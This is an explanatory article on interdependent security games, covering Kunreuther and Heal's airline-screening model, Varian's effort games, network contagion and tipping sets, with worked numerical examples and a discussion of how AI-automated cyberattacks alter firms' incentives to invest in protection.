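# Interdependent Security Games When AI Automates Attacks

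## How one organisation's security affects another's

In game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, an interdependent security game models a group whose members each decide whether to pay for protection, when each member's risk depends partly on what the others decide. Researchers use these models to work out why firms spend too little on security, and sometimes too much, and what governments or insurers could do about it.

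Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, built the first model of this kind around an airline deciding whether to install a system to check baggage for bombs. The system protects the airline's planes from bags that its own passengers check in, but not from bags transferred from other airlines, because a connection leaves too little time to inspect them again. At the time, El Al was the only airline that inspected transferred bags. Their real example is Pan Am flight 103, which blew up over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. Someone had checked in the bomb at Malta, in a bag that travelled through Frankfurt to London and onto Pan Am's plane. Nobody inspected the bag at Frankfurt or Heathrow.

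Lax airlines leave a careful one with a risk that its own screening cannot remove, and they also make that screening worth less. Kunreuther and Heal assume that two bombs on a plane do no more damage than one, so catching an airline's own dangerous bag gains it nothing if a transferred bag destroys the plane anyway. If two bombs did twice the damage of one, screening would keep its full value, and no airline's decision would depend on the others'. Under their assumption, an airline that expects the rest to stay lax has a reason to stay lax too. All of them may end up without screening, although each would be better off if all had it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress required airlines to screen all checked bags.

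Computers on a shared network have the same problem in a worse form. Owners can guard their machines against attacks from outside, but they usually trust traffic from inside the network, so a hacker who gets into one weak machine can often reach the rest. A bag can destroy only one plane, but a virus can keep copying itself. The danger to a protected computer therefore keeps rising as unprotected ones are added, whereas adding airlines lowers the chance that a given bag ends up on any particular airline's plane. Kunreuther and Heal find that on a very large network, protection is never worth its cost to an owner who expects nobody else to buy it.

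That last result depends on one compromised machine being able to reach all the others. In their example of fire in an apartment building, the damage spreads less far. Heal's building insurance agent had told him that a serious fire usually ruins the floor where it starts and damages two floors above and two below, so a sprinkler keeps its value however tall the building is. A firm that divides its network into closed segments gets a similar benefit.

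### Flaws, exploits, patches and botnets

The first definition of *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, is a weakness in an information system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. This includes a careless password policy as well as a programming error. Suppose that a firm's mail server lets anyone who sends it a certain malformed request read its mailboxes. That flaw is a vulnerability, and the malformed request, or the program that sends it, is the exploit. The patch is the change to the installed software that corrects the flaw.

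Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) explain in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* that risk usually rises once a software flaw becomes public, because attackers are then more likely to write exploits for it. Yet before installing a patch, an organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch, or update other software that works with the patched program. Managers may also resist patching because it requires downtime and can cause more if something goes wrong. Sometimes no patch is available because the vendor has not finished it or no longer supports the product. In a patching game, most of the cost of protection may be disruption, such as downtime and testing, rather than the few minutes spent installing the patch.

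A botnet is a network of compromised devices that an attacker controls remotely, usually to harm third parties. The devices may be routers, smart TVs or security cameras running old software, and according to *About Botnets*, by New Zealand's NCSC, their owners often do not know that they belong to a botnet. In October 2024 the internet company Cloudflare blocked an attack in which about 13,000 devices flooded one of its customers with traffic, the largest attack of its type on record at that time. The target bears most of the harm in such an attack. Owners pay for the electricity when an attacker uses their devices to generate cryptocurrency, but the owner of a camera that sends junk traffic to a stranger has little reason to act.

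### Externalities, public goods and equilibrium

An externality is a cost or benefit that one party's choice creates for others who have no say in it, and the neglected camera creates a harmful one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents in finance, and its underinvestment theorem rests on the externality that Kunreuther and Heal described.

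A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to pay for it. One example is a freely published list of the addresses that attackers are using, since any firm can block those addresses without making the list less useful to others. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, argue that much of cybersecurity is a public good. They compare it to vaccination, which also protects unvaccinated people, and conclude that markets will provide too little of it without government coordination. The argument applies well to protection whose benefits spill over to others, but less well to measures such as backups, which mostly help the firm that keeps them.

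Free-riding means spending less on protection because others' spending already protects you. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) gives a two-player example in which each player pays for a safeguard, more reliable safeguards cost disproportionately more, and both players are safe if either safeguard works. If the cost is such that a player alone would buy a safeguard that works half the time, two players will each buy one that works a third of the time, because each counts on the other. They are then safe 56% of the time, compared with 75% if both had bought as if alone, and each is worse off even after the saving in cost. When protection is cheap enough, however, a little free-riding leaves both players better off, because players who ignore each other both buy nearly perfect safeguards and pay twice for the same safety.

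The airlines hold back because the others do not screen, and would be more willing to screen if the others did, so they are not free-riding in this sense. In the two-safeguard example, more spending by one player makes the other want to spend less. A subsidy to a few members of the group will therefore lead the rest to invest in the airline case and to spend less in the two-safeguard case, so an analyst has to know early on which of the two a situation resembles.

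A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In Kunreuther and Heal's two-airline example, screening costs an airline 185 and reduces its expected losses by 200 if the other airline screens, but by only 180 if the other does not. "Both screen" and "neither screens" are therefore both equilibria, though the second is worse for both airlines. This is a coordination problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by not cooperating whatever the others do, but here assurance may be enough, because an airline that trusts the other to screen will want to screen too.

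Tipping occurs when a few members of a group change their choice and the whole group then moves from one equilibrium to another. Kunreuther and Heal took the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. If enough of the airlines that transfer bags to one another start screening, the remaining risk from transfers becomes so small that screening is worthwhile for the rest, and they follow on their own. An industry association could start the process. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association, IATA, could have required its members to check every bag and to refuse transfers from airlines that did not.

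### Contagion and displacement

One organisation's protection helps others by reducing contagion, the spread of harm from one compromised organisation to another. But it can also hurt them by causing displacement, in which an attacker moves to another target because the first one is better protected.

Kunreuther and Heal illustrated displacement with burglar alarms in an earlier version of their paper, dated April 2002. Suppose a thief picks one of ten identical houses at random, so each has a one-in-ten risk. If one household installs a perfect alarm and puts up a sign saying so, its risk falls to zero and the risk to each of the other nine rises to one in nine. The street still has one burglary, and the household doesn't compensate its neighbours for their extra risk.

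The effect of one household's protection on its neighbours depends largely on whether the attacker can see it. If the household tells only the police about its alarm, a thief cannot tell which house to avoid and may be deterred from the whole street. Kunreuther and Heal compare this to LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. They cite a 1998 study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, who found that in high-crime areas one additional LoJack brought society as much as 15 times what it cost, while buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. People therefore have an incentive to buy too many visible alarms and too few hidden devices.

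Most protection against cyberattack both helps and harms other organisations. A firm that patches its mail server is less likely to pass an intruder on to its customers, but more likely to send that intruder to a competitor. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) models both effects, with the operators of a power grid in mind. Several defenders each protect a set of targets, and an attacker observes the defences and then strikes one target. When harm cannot spread between targets, the defenders overspend because each tries not to be the easiest target. When harm spreads easily, they can underspend badly, by an amount that depends on the number of defenders.

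The original baggage model leaves out displacement because it assumes a fixed chance of a bomb, whatever the airlines do. Kunreuther and Heal say in a footnote that terrorists may respond to security measures, which would change the chances. Someone who applies the model to a case that is mostly displacement will recommend a subsidy for protection, and the subsidy will pay for moving attacks from one target to another.

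### What cheap attacks change

Attack automation is the use of AI to find flaws, write exploits and run attacks with little human labour. Stages of an attack that were limited by the supply of skilled people now depend more on computing power, which attackers can buy. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) calls this a move from economies of skill to economies of scale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency found that the new tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and are cheap to run at scale, but exploit no new weaknesses. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise forecasts more speed, scale and efficiency, with much the same goals. More frequent attacks make a firm's own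 protection more valuable, but they also make harm more likely to arrive through an unprotected partner, which makes that protection less valuable. Automation may also weaken displacement, the shifting of attacks from protected firms to others, because an attacker who can afford to try every firm has no need to choose between them. A firm would then lose the motive to spend on looking harder to attack than its neighbours. Which of these effects is largest depends on the numbers in the case. Bono expects too much spending on private defence and too little on shared detection, but this is a conjecture he has not formally derived for a population of defenders.

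### The order of work

An analysis of such a case goes through six steps, and each needs the results of the one before.

1. Choose the game. Decide how harm travels in the group, whether like a bag, a virus or a fire, and whether others' protection makes a firm want more protection or less. The basic quantities are the number of firms (n), the cost of protection (c), the chance that an unprotected firm is hit directly (p), the chance that it passes harm on to some other firm (q) and the loss if hit (L).
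2. Solve it. Find the Nash equilibria and compare them with what would be best for the group as a whole. This step also gives the expected loss a firm suffers through the others (X), and shows whether some small set of firms could tip the rest.
3. Add the attacker. Replace the fixed chances with someone who weighs the gain from each target against the cost of attacking it. Displacement enters the model here.
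4. Recalculate with cheaper attacks, and see whether the equilibrium moves or disappears.
5. Estimate the quantities and test the predictions against data. For software the main measurements are the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use in an attack and the time until organisations install the fix. This is the weakest step in practice. Dykstra and Yurcik point out that nobody knows how many data breaches happened last year, and that how malware spreads from one system to another is often unclear, so any figure for q needs a wide range around it.
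6. Choose a remedy, such as liability, insurance, a mandate or a subsidy. This comes last because a measure that cures underspending under contagion can make overspending worse under displacement.

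## Choosing the game that fits the case

An analyst first has to settle how the members' efforts combine into shared security. Suppose that nine of ten firms on a shared system make 90% of their maximum effort, and the tenth makes none. If security depends on the average effort, the group reaches 81% of the security it could have. If it depends on the least careful firm, the group has no security, and if it depends on the most careful, the group reaches 90%.

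### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian uses a city's defences to explain these cases. A wall's strength may depend on the sum of its builders' work (total effort) or on its lowest point (weakest link). If a city has several walls, its defence may depend only on the highest (best shot).

Each player in his model chooses an effort e, which costs k per unit, and gains v if the system works. The combined effort is F, and the chance that the system works is P(F), which rises with F at a decreasing rate. A player's payoff is P(F) × v − k × e. The three cases differ only in whether F is the sum of the efforts, the smallest effort or the largest.

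Suppose two firms run a service together. Firm A gains 40 if the service works and pays 2.5 per unit of effort, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 16. Firm B gains 9 and pays 1 per unit, a ratio of 9. The probability that the service works is P(F) = F/(1 + F), where F is the firms' combined effort, so an effort of 1 gives a 50% chance of success, 2 gives 67% and 3 gives 75%. A firm with gain v and unit cost k adds effort until the expected gain from a little more equals its cost, that is, until v/(1 + F)² = k. Acting alone, A would stop at an effort of 3 and B at 2.

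**Total effort.** Each firm tops up the other's effort to the level it wants for itself. If A supplies 3, B already has more than it would supply on its own, so it does nothing. A split where B supplies 2 and A supplies 1 would not last. At a total of 3, another unit is worth only about 0.56 to B and costs it 1, so B would cut back and A would fill the gap until A was doing everything. In Varian's general result, the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost sets the system's reliability and all the others free-ride.

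The social optimum is the set of choices that gives the group the highest combined payoff. Success is worth 49 to the two firms together, and B is the cheaper supplier, so B should do all the work and supply 6. The chance of success would rise from 75% to 86%, and the combined payoff from 29 to 36. In equilibrium, A does all the work and total effort is too low. B would not take over the work unpaid, since its own payoff would fall from 6.8 to 1.7, but A would gain 11.8 and could pay B to do it. Such bargains are harder in large groups, because a member that refuses to pay still gets the protection. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, prove that no system of taxes and rewards can always bring about the socially optimal efforts, keep participation voluntary and balance its budget.

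The shortfall grows with the number of firms. Ten firms like B would still supply a total of 2, although the best total for them is about 8.5. Their combined cost, including effort and expected losses, would be 32 when it could be 18. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, use a standard measure of this waste, the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For these ten firms it is about 1.8.

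In the weakest-link game, effort beyond the other firm's is wasted, so each firm matches the other up to its own limit, which is 3 for A and 2 for B. Any equal pair of efforts from 0 to 2 is an equilibrium. Neither firm free-rides, because a firm that reduces its effort lowers its own chance of success too. In the best equilibrium, both firms supply an effort of 2 and the service works 67% of the time. At the social optimum, each supplies about 2.7 and the service works 73% of the time.

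The gap between those two outcomes is small, with combined payoffs of 25.7 and 26.3. The larger danger is the equilibrium in which both firms supply nothing and get nothing. Varian thinks the best equilibrium is the likely one because both firms prefer it. That is reasonable for two firms that talk to each other, but less so for a large group. *A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games*, by Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan, describes a version in which members can limit their own losses instead of protecting the group. When there are many members, a rumour that one may cut its effort is enough to make the good equilibrium collapse.

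**Best shot.** Only the larger effort counts. Varian treats this case as equivalent to total effort, with A supplying 3 and B nothing. With these numbers, that is an equilibrium but not the only one. If B supplies 2, A has a 67% chance of success without any effort, which is worth 26.7 to it. Supplying 3 units itself would leave A with 22.5, so it stays idle. Under total effort, A would come out ahead by adding one unit to B's two, but here it would have to supply all three itself. Either firm may therefore end up doing the work, and each has a reason to wait for the other. The social optimum is the same as under total effort, with B supplying 6.

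The order in which the firms move also matters. Under total effort, if A can commit first to doing nothing, B will supply 2, and the chance of success falls from 75% to 67%. Under weakest link, moving in sequence helps, because the first firm chooses 2, the second matches it, and the worse equilibria disappear.

An analyst can usually tell the three cases apart by asking whether the group's security would improve if its most careless member worked one more hour, and whether it would improve if its most careful member did. In a weakest-link case, only the careless member's extra hour helps. In a best-shot case, only the careful member's does, and under total effort, either one's does.

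Group size also matters if the members differ. As a group adds members at random, its best member gets better and its worst gets worse, so Varian finds that total-effort systems become more reliable as they grow, while weakest-link systems become less reliable.

### Yes-or-no protection with contagion

In all three of Varian's cases, the system either works or fails for everybody. This is seldom true of connected firms, because an intruder can ruin one without harming its neighbour. The interdependent security game that Kunreuther and Heal built for airlines fits better here, since it gives each firm its own risk and a yes-or-no choice about investing in security.

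Treating protection as a yes-or-no choice seems to do little harm, even though real protection comes in degrees. Laszka and colleagues cite a sensitivity analysis in which the difference between yes-or-no and graded choices mattered only in a few boundary cases of limited practical importance.

It matters far more whether a firm's protection still works when the harm comes through another firm. Laszka and colleagues call protection partial if it fails in that case, as the airlines' screening does, and complete if it holds, as a fully effective vaccine does. Partial protection can produce the airlines' coordination problem, while complete protection makes each firm less willing to invest when others have, because less harm can then reach it through them. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008) similarly distinguishes "weak" from "strong" protection for infections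 that spread between computers. According to Laszka and colleagues, its strong version always has a single equilibrium. The weak version can have two, one in which everyone invests and one in which nobody does, the first of which is better.

The analyst has to identify the threat before choosing the game, because the same patch can belong to either class. A mail server patch stops the exploit whoever sends it, so it protects completely against a worm that relies on that one flaw, and firms will free-ride on each other's patching. The patch does nothing against an intruder who steals a supplier's password and logs in normally, so the firm is still exposed to other firms' security failures, as the airlines are.

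### Networks, and attackers who aim

The simplest yes-or-no game treats all firms as equally able to harm one another. When some firms have many more connections than others, the analyst needs a network model such as the one in *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016). In this model, each firm pays for a chance of being immune, and each increase in that chance costs more than the last. An attack starts at one firm and spreads along the links through every firm that is not immune. A firm's risk of infection is the chance that the attack reaches it multiplied by the chance that it is not immune.

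Suppose first that the attack starts at random. A firm's own spending then has no effect on whether the infection reaches it. The firm spends until a little more immunity would cost as much as the risk it removes, and it ignores the protection this gives firms further along the network. If all firms are alike and hold equivalent positions in the network, they all spend too little in the symmetric equilibrium, where each makes the same choice.

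Lopsided networks can behave differently, because one firm's neglect pushes others to spend more. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network Security and Contagion*, the working paper that preceded the article, describe a star network in which one central firm is linked to four others. In one equilibrium the central firm buys only a 20% chance of immunity and the four outer firms buy complete immunity. The social optimum is the reverse, with a fully immune central firm and outer firms at 20%. The optimum has four times as many expected infections, 0.64 against 0.16, but protection costs so much less that the group's total cost, counting both infections and spending, is about 1.04 rather than 1.44, in units of one firm's loss.

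That example works only if protection is cheap enough for the outer firms to protect themselves fully. In the 2016 article, Acemoglu and colleagues show that when protection is so costly that everyone buys only a little, every firm spends less than would be best for the group. The shortfall is largest at the firm on the most paths between others, because each firm invests according to its own exposure rather than how many others it shields. Measuring this requires a full map of the network, which few firms have. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (2015) requires less information, relating investment to the number of links each firm has.

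When the attacker can see everyone's defences and choose where to strike, one firm's spending displaces attacks onto the others, which respond by spending more. In an example with two linked firms, Acemoglu and colleagues find that each buys a 66% chance of immunity when 63% would be best for both. The result depends on how easily the attacker can aim. If concentrating on one victim is hard, attacks fall almost evenly and the firms underspend again. De Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion for people who share confidential information with their contacts. In their model, random attacks always lead to underinvestment, while aimed attacks can lead to too much or too little investment, depending on how closely the players are linked.

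An attack counts as "aimed" here only if the attacker responds to the victim's defences. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, attackers who pick victims by size or industry, without regard to their defences, produce results very similar to those of random attacks. An analyst therefore needs evidence that attackers notice defences and respond to them, not just a list of who gets attacked.

The weakest-target game in *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) is at the far end. The attacker always breaks into the least protected player and leaves the rest unharmed, as a spammer who can use any machine might. Each player wants to be slightly better protected than the least protected one, and for almost all values of the costs and losses the players spend more than is best for the group.

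### Matching games to settings

| Setting | Game | What to expect in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Patching inside connected firms | Yes-or-no game with contagion | Possibly all or none, if harm can get round the patch; some free-riding, if it cannot |
| Finding flaws in a shared open-source library | Best shot, or total effort if reviewers check different parts | One or a few do the work, and less of it than is best |
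| Consumer devices in a botnet | Total effort, by owners who gain almost nothing | Hardly anyone acts |
| A secret that several partners hold | Weakest link | Equal effort, from none up to the least willing partner's limit |
| A software supplier with many customers | Network model, with the supplier at the centre | Supplier spends too little; customers may spend too much |
| Similar firms, and an attacker who wants any one of them | Weakest target | Too much spending |

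Some cases contain two games. Finding flaws in an open-source library (code that anyone may read and reuse) is a best-shot game, because if one careful reviewer finds a flaw and the maintainers publish a fix, every user can have it. Each firm then decides separately whether to install the fix, and that decision belongs in the first row.

Botnets barely fit the total-effort game. Each cleaned device slightly weakens an attack, so the owners' efforts do add up. But with the P(F) used above, the first unit of effort is worth v to a device's owner, and for the neglected camera v is close to zero. An owner whose v is below k does nothing even if every other owner also does nothing, so the neglect has little to do with free-riding.

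For the supplier case, the star model is a reason to check the supplier's own security first. Customers who see their supplier neglecting security may spend heavily to protect themselves, and observers can mistake that spending for a sign that the group is well run.

### What goes wrong with the wrong game

Weakest-link reasoning, though popular in computer security, predicts far more harm than anyone sees when applied to the whole internet. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* starts from the common rule that a user must block every possible attack. If that were true of everyone, almost any single precaution would be worthless, and the many people who skip most precautions would be in constant trouble, yet most of them escape regular harm. This is partly because even two million attackers would face a thousand users each. That explanation counts human attackers, so it is weaker when attacks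 are automated.

The cost of an attack also affects which game fits. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses the example of a bank password based on the name of the owner's dog. Knowing the name may open an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the accounts are worth. An attacker who targets many people at once has to make a profit on average, so the defence they face is closer to total effort than to the weakest link. The weakest link is still the right model for a single company that a determined intruder has already chosen.

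Mistaking a coordination problem for free-riding wastes money. Suppose firms A and B are in the weakest-link game and stuck at zero effort. An analyst who assumes they are in the total-effort game will blame free-riding and recommend a subsidy that raises the effort of B, the cheaper supplier, to 6. A will match B only up to 3, so half of B's effort achieves nothing. The combined payoff is 23.3, before subtracting any cost of raising the subsidy. If the firms had instead agreed to supply 2 each, the combined payoff would have been 25.7, and neither would have had a reason to break the agreement. In a larger group, a published minimum standard can serve the same purpose as the agreement, because every member then knows which of the many equilibria to expect.

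The opposite mistake is to rely on a pledge when members free-ride. Under total effort, if A promises to supply 3, B's best reply is to supply nothing. If the group is a star, a subsidy at the same rate for every firm pays customers to buy more protection, even though the supplier is the one with too little and the customers may already be buying too much.

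## Solving the game and finding who can tip it

When harm can reach a firm through others no matter how well it protects itself, the game to solve is the yes-or-no game with contagion. The simplest case, from Kunreuther and Heal's April 2002 working paper, has two identical firms. An attack hits an unprotected firm directly with probability p = 0.1, and an unprotected firm passes harm on to the other with probability q = 0.2. A firm that suffers harm loses L = 1,000. Protection costs c = 95, removes the direct risk completely, and prevents the firm from passing harm on.

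### Two firms

Each cell gives the expected cost to firm 1 and then to firm 2, counting both protection and losses.

| | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 invests** | 95, 95 | 295, 100 |
| **Firm 1 does not** | 100, 295 | 280, 280 |

If only firm 1 invests, it pays 95 and still expects to lose qL = 200 through firm 2. If neither invests, each firm expects to lose pL = 100 to direct attacks and another 180 through the other firm. The second figure is 180 rather than 200 because a firm can suffer the loss only once, so harm from the other firm counts only in the 90% of cases without a direct hit.

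If firm 2 invests, firm 1 pays 95 with protection and expects to lose 100 without it, so it invests too. If firm 2 does not invest, firm 1's expected cost is 295 with protection and 280 without, so it does not invest either. Firm 2 reasons the same way, so there are two Nash equilibria, one where both firms invest and one where neither does.

Protection is worth pL = 100 to a firm whose partner invests, but only pL(1 − q) = 80 to a firm whose partner does not, because there is a 20% chance that the harm will arrive through the partner. When c is between 80 and 100, there are two equilibria, one where both firms invest and one where neither does. (The working paper prints this range backwards in one place.) Below 80, a firm invests whatever the other does. Above 100, neither invests. Between 100 and 280, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both invested, but a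 promise from the other firm to invest does not help.

### Ten firms

Now suppose there are n firms, and harm that leaves an unprotected firm is equally likely to reach any of the others. Each unprotected firm then has a chance of q/(n − 1) of harming any particular firm. If k of the others are unprotected, the chance that a firm escapes harm from all of them is (1 − q/(n − 1))^k, so its expected loss through the others is

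X = [1 − (1 − q/(n − 1))^k] × L

A firm that invests has an expected cost of c + X, and one that does not has pL + (1 − p)X. Investing is cheaper if

c < p(L − X)

With ten firms and the same p, q and L, the results are as follows. The last column uses a protection cost of 90.

| Unprotected others (k) | Expected loss through them (X) | Worth of protection, p(L − X) | Best choice if c = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
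| 0 | 0 | 100.0 | Invest |
| 1 | 22 | 97.8 | Invest |
| 2 | 44 | 95.6 | Invest |
| 3 | 65 | 93.5 | Invest |
| 4 | 86 | 91.4 | Invest |
| 5 | 106 | 89.4 | Do not invest |
| 6 | 126 | 87.4 | Do not invest |
| 7 | 146 | 85.4 | Do not invest |
| 8 | 165 | 83.5 | Do not invest |
| 9 | 183 | 81.7 | Do not invest |

Two equilibria therefore exist for any cost between about 81.7 and 100. The working paper lists X for ten unprotected airlines as 18.4, and later as 18.6, but its own formula gives 183. The printed figures are close to p times X, which is why the paper's threshold of 81.6 is nearly right.

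The case with ten firms and c = 90 is the baseline from here on. In the good equilibrium, each firm pays 90, for a total of 900. This is the lowest possible total, since a firm that skips protection loses at least 100 on average. In the bad equilibrium, each firm expects to lose about 265, including 165 that comes through the other nine firms, for a total of about 2,650. The price of anarchy, the ratio of the two totals, is therefore 2.9.

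In the bad equilibrium, a firm that invests alone pays 90 for protection worth 81.7, which leaves it 8.3 worse off. Its investment also lowers the other nine firms' expected losses by a combined 150. Each firm avoids the small loss by not investing, even though its investment would make the group as a whole better off.

If the firms are identical and do not choose at random, the group cannot settle with some firms investing and the rest not. Kunreuther and Heal prove this by contradiction. An investing firm always faces one more unprotected firm among the others than a non-investing firm does, because the non-investor doesn't count itself. If protection is worth its cost to the investor despite that extra unprotected firm, it must be worth more than its cost to the non-investor, which would then invest too.

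### The tipping set

If five of the ten firms invest, each of the other five faces only four other unprotected firms. Protection is then worth 91.4 to each of them, so they invest too. If only four firms invest, each of the remaining six faces five other unprotected firms, and protection is worth 89.4, slightly less than it costs. The tipping set therefore has five members, and because the firms are identical, it can be any five.

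Those five firms must keep investing until the others respond. At first, each faces five unprotected firms and would save 0.6 by dropping out. *Supermodularity and Tipping* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2006) therefore defines a tipping set as a group whose members must invest. The group can tip the game if the only equilibrium for everyone else is then to invest too. An analyst relying on volunteers should look for six firms, because each would then face only four unprotected firms and have no reason to drop out.

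The size of the tipping set depends heavily on cost. At a cost of 83, one firm would be enough to tip the rest, and at 99 it would take nine. The share of firms in the set depends much less on how many firms there are, provided that harm leaving one firm still reaches at most one other. In a group of 100 firms with the baseline numbers, the set has 47 members, still close to half.

Harm that copies itself changes the answer far more. Suppose an unprotected firm has a 20% chance of harming each of the other nine, as with a virus, rather than a 20% chance of harming just one of them. A single unprotected firm then lowers the value of protection to 80 for every other firm. At a cost of 90, nobody invests unless everyone else does, and the tipping set grows from five firms to nine. An industry association that could recruit only half its members could therefore tip the rest when the harm reaches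 one firm, but not when it copies itself.

### Firms that differ

Most groups contain a few firms that could do much more damage to the others than the rest could. Heal and Kunreuther give a rule for finding the smallest tipping set in these groups. They rank the firms by how much each one's investment would raise the value of protection to the others, then add firms to the set from the top until the total increase covers the gap between the cost of protection and its value when nobody invests. In the baseline the gap is 8.3, and each of the first five firms closes about 1.9 to 2.0 of it.

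The rule requires that a firm's investment help all the others equally and that the size of that help not depend on who else has invested. If only the second condition fails, the analyst can rank the remaining firms again after each addition. If the first fails, the analyst has to search the possible groups, which is easy for ten firms (1,024 groups) but soon becomes impractical as the number of firms grows. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, consider equal help implausible for airlines, which exchange more bags with some partners than with others, but realistic for computers on a shared network.

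Suppose that one of the ten firms supplies software to the other nine. Protection costs the supplier 95, compared with 90 for a customer. If the supplier is unprotected, it has a 12% chance of harming each customer, compared with 2.2% for an ordinary member. The supplier and any four customers can tip the rest, but without the supplier it takes seven customers. While the supplier is unprotected, protection is worth at most 88 to a customer, which is less than it costs, so no other customer will follow until the supplier invests. The supplier invests only when no more than two customers are unprotected. The analyst should therefore put the firm with the largest effect on others into the set first, even if it is not the easiest to persuade.

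Kunreuther and Heal work through a similar case with three airlines. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10% direct risk and a 10% chance of harming each of the others. Airline 3 has a 20% direct risk and a 30% chance of harming each of the others. While nobody else screens, screening is worth 63 to airline 1 or 2 but costs 85, and it is worth 162 to airline 3 but costs 200. So nobody screens, and the expected losses are 433 each for airlines 1 and 2 and 352 for airline 3. If a regulator makes airline 3 screen, screening becomes worth 90 to each of the other two, so they screen too. Costs then fall to 85 each for airlines 1 and 2 and 200 for airline 3. Airlines 1 and 2 gain enough that they could pay airline 3 to go first.

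A cascade is a tipping process in which the firms follow one at a time, each because of those before it. If screening costs airline 2 95 instead of 85, airline 3's move is enough to persuade airline 1 but not airline 2. Once airline 1 has also invested, no risk from others remains, screening is worth 100 to airline 2, and it follows. (The working paper has the two in the wrong order.)

Differences in cost can even start a cascade with no outside push. Suppose the ten firms' costs are 81, 83, 85 and so on up to 99, which keeps the average at the baseline of 90. The first firm invests on its own, because protection is worth 81.7 to it even when no other firm is protected. Protection is then worth 83.5 to the second firm, whose cost is 83, so it invests too, and this continues until all ten have invested. The bad equilibrium, in which no firm invests, has disappeared. But if the first firm's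 cost were 82, no firm would invest first, and all ten could stay unprotected.

A cascade can also stop partway. If the firm with a cost of 89 had a cost of 92 instead, the first four firms would invest, the other six would not, and none would have a reason to change. With two firms, a split like this requires costs that differ by at least pqL = 20. With ten firms, a difference of about 2 can be enough, so the all-or-nothing result for identical firms can fail when costs differ only slightly. The model is therefore consistent with an industry in which some firms patch quickly and others slowly.

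Heal and Kunreuther point out that tipping depends on how close the other firms are to investing as well as on how much harm the first movers had been causing. A firm whose cost is above pL will never invest voluntarily, whatever the others do, so it has to be in the group that someone pays or compels. In the baseline, one such firm would not stop the other nine from investing, because with one firm unprotected, protection would still be worth 97.8 to each of them and cost 90.

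The smallest tipping set is not always the cheapest to persuade, although Kunreuther and Heal state that it is. Their proof shows only that the cheapest set has no unnecessary members, which can also be true of a larger set. Suppose airline 3 has a 30% direct risk and a screening cost of 295. It can still tip the other two by itself, but it would need a payment of 52 to cover its shortfall. Airlines 1 and 2 would need only 22 each, 44 in total, and once they had invested, airline 3 would invest without payment. Anyone planning a subsidy should therefore compare the costs of several tipping sets before choosing one.

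### Where the baseline is sensitive

The baseline depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real case. For example, it assumes that firms are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average losses and treat a 10% chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 100. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost 1,000 might pay more than 100 to avoid that risk.

Perfect protection matters more because protection costs 90 and is worth at most 100. If it stops only 85% of direct attacks, it is worth at most 85, and no firm buys it even when all the others have. The good equilibrium needs protection that stops at least 90% of direct attacks. Few security products can reliably stop that many, although a patch for one specific flaw might.

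The assumption that a firm suffers at most one loss is plausible for an aircraft, but much less so for a company that can pay a ransom in March and lose its customer records in June. Suppose a firm harmed both directly and through others in the same period suffers an extra loss from the second event. If that extra loss is more than about 45% of the first, protection is worth over 90 even when nobody else invests, so the bad equilibrium and the coordination problem both disappear. An analyst should therefore estimate the extra loss early.

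The value of q is also easy to get wrong. In Kunreuther and Heal's formulas, q is the overall chance that an unprotected firm harms another, although they describe it as the chance that an airline passes on a dangerous bag once it has accepted one. The formulas don't separately account for the chance of accepting the bag, so an analyst who has measured how often breaches spread must first multiply that figure by the chance of a breach. If 20% of breaches spread and 10% of unprotected firms have one, the right input is 0.02. Protection would then be worth at least 98 to every firm, and all ten would invest.

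In the baseline, q is 0.2 and p is 0.1, so an unprotected firm is twice as likely to pass harm on as to suffer a direct hit. This can happen with baggage, since a bomb that moves to another plane leaves the first one intact, or when an intruder uses a firm's systems only to reach its customers. But for a virus that damages every machine it enters, Heal and Kunreuther assume that the chance of passing it on is no greater than the chance of catching it.

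Finally, p and q stay the same whatever the firms do, so the baseline leaves out displacement.

### What people do in the laboratory

Real players seldom settle into either equilibrium. In *Interdependent security experiments* (Shafran, 2010), 95 students in groups of five or seven played a game with two equilibria. In the basic version, seven players each started a round with 30 cents and could lose 24. Protection cost 4 cents. If nobody else paid for it, protection cut a player's chance of a loss only from 40% to 38%, but if everyone else did, it cut the chance from 28% to 8%. Protecting was the better choice on average once five of the other six players did so. In the first 15 rounds, groups reached an equilibrium only about 3% of the time and showed no sign of moving towards one.

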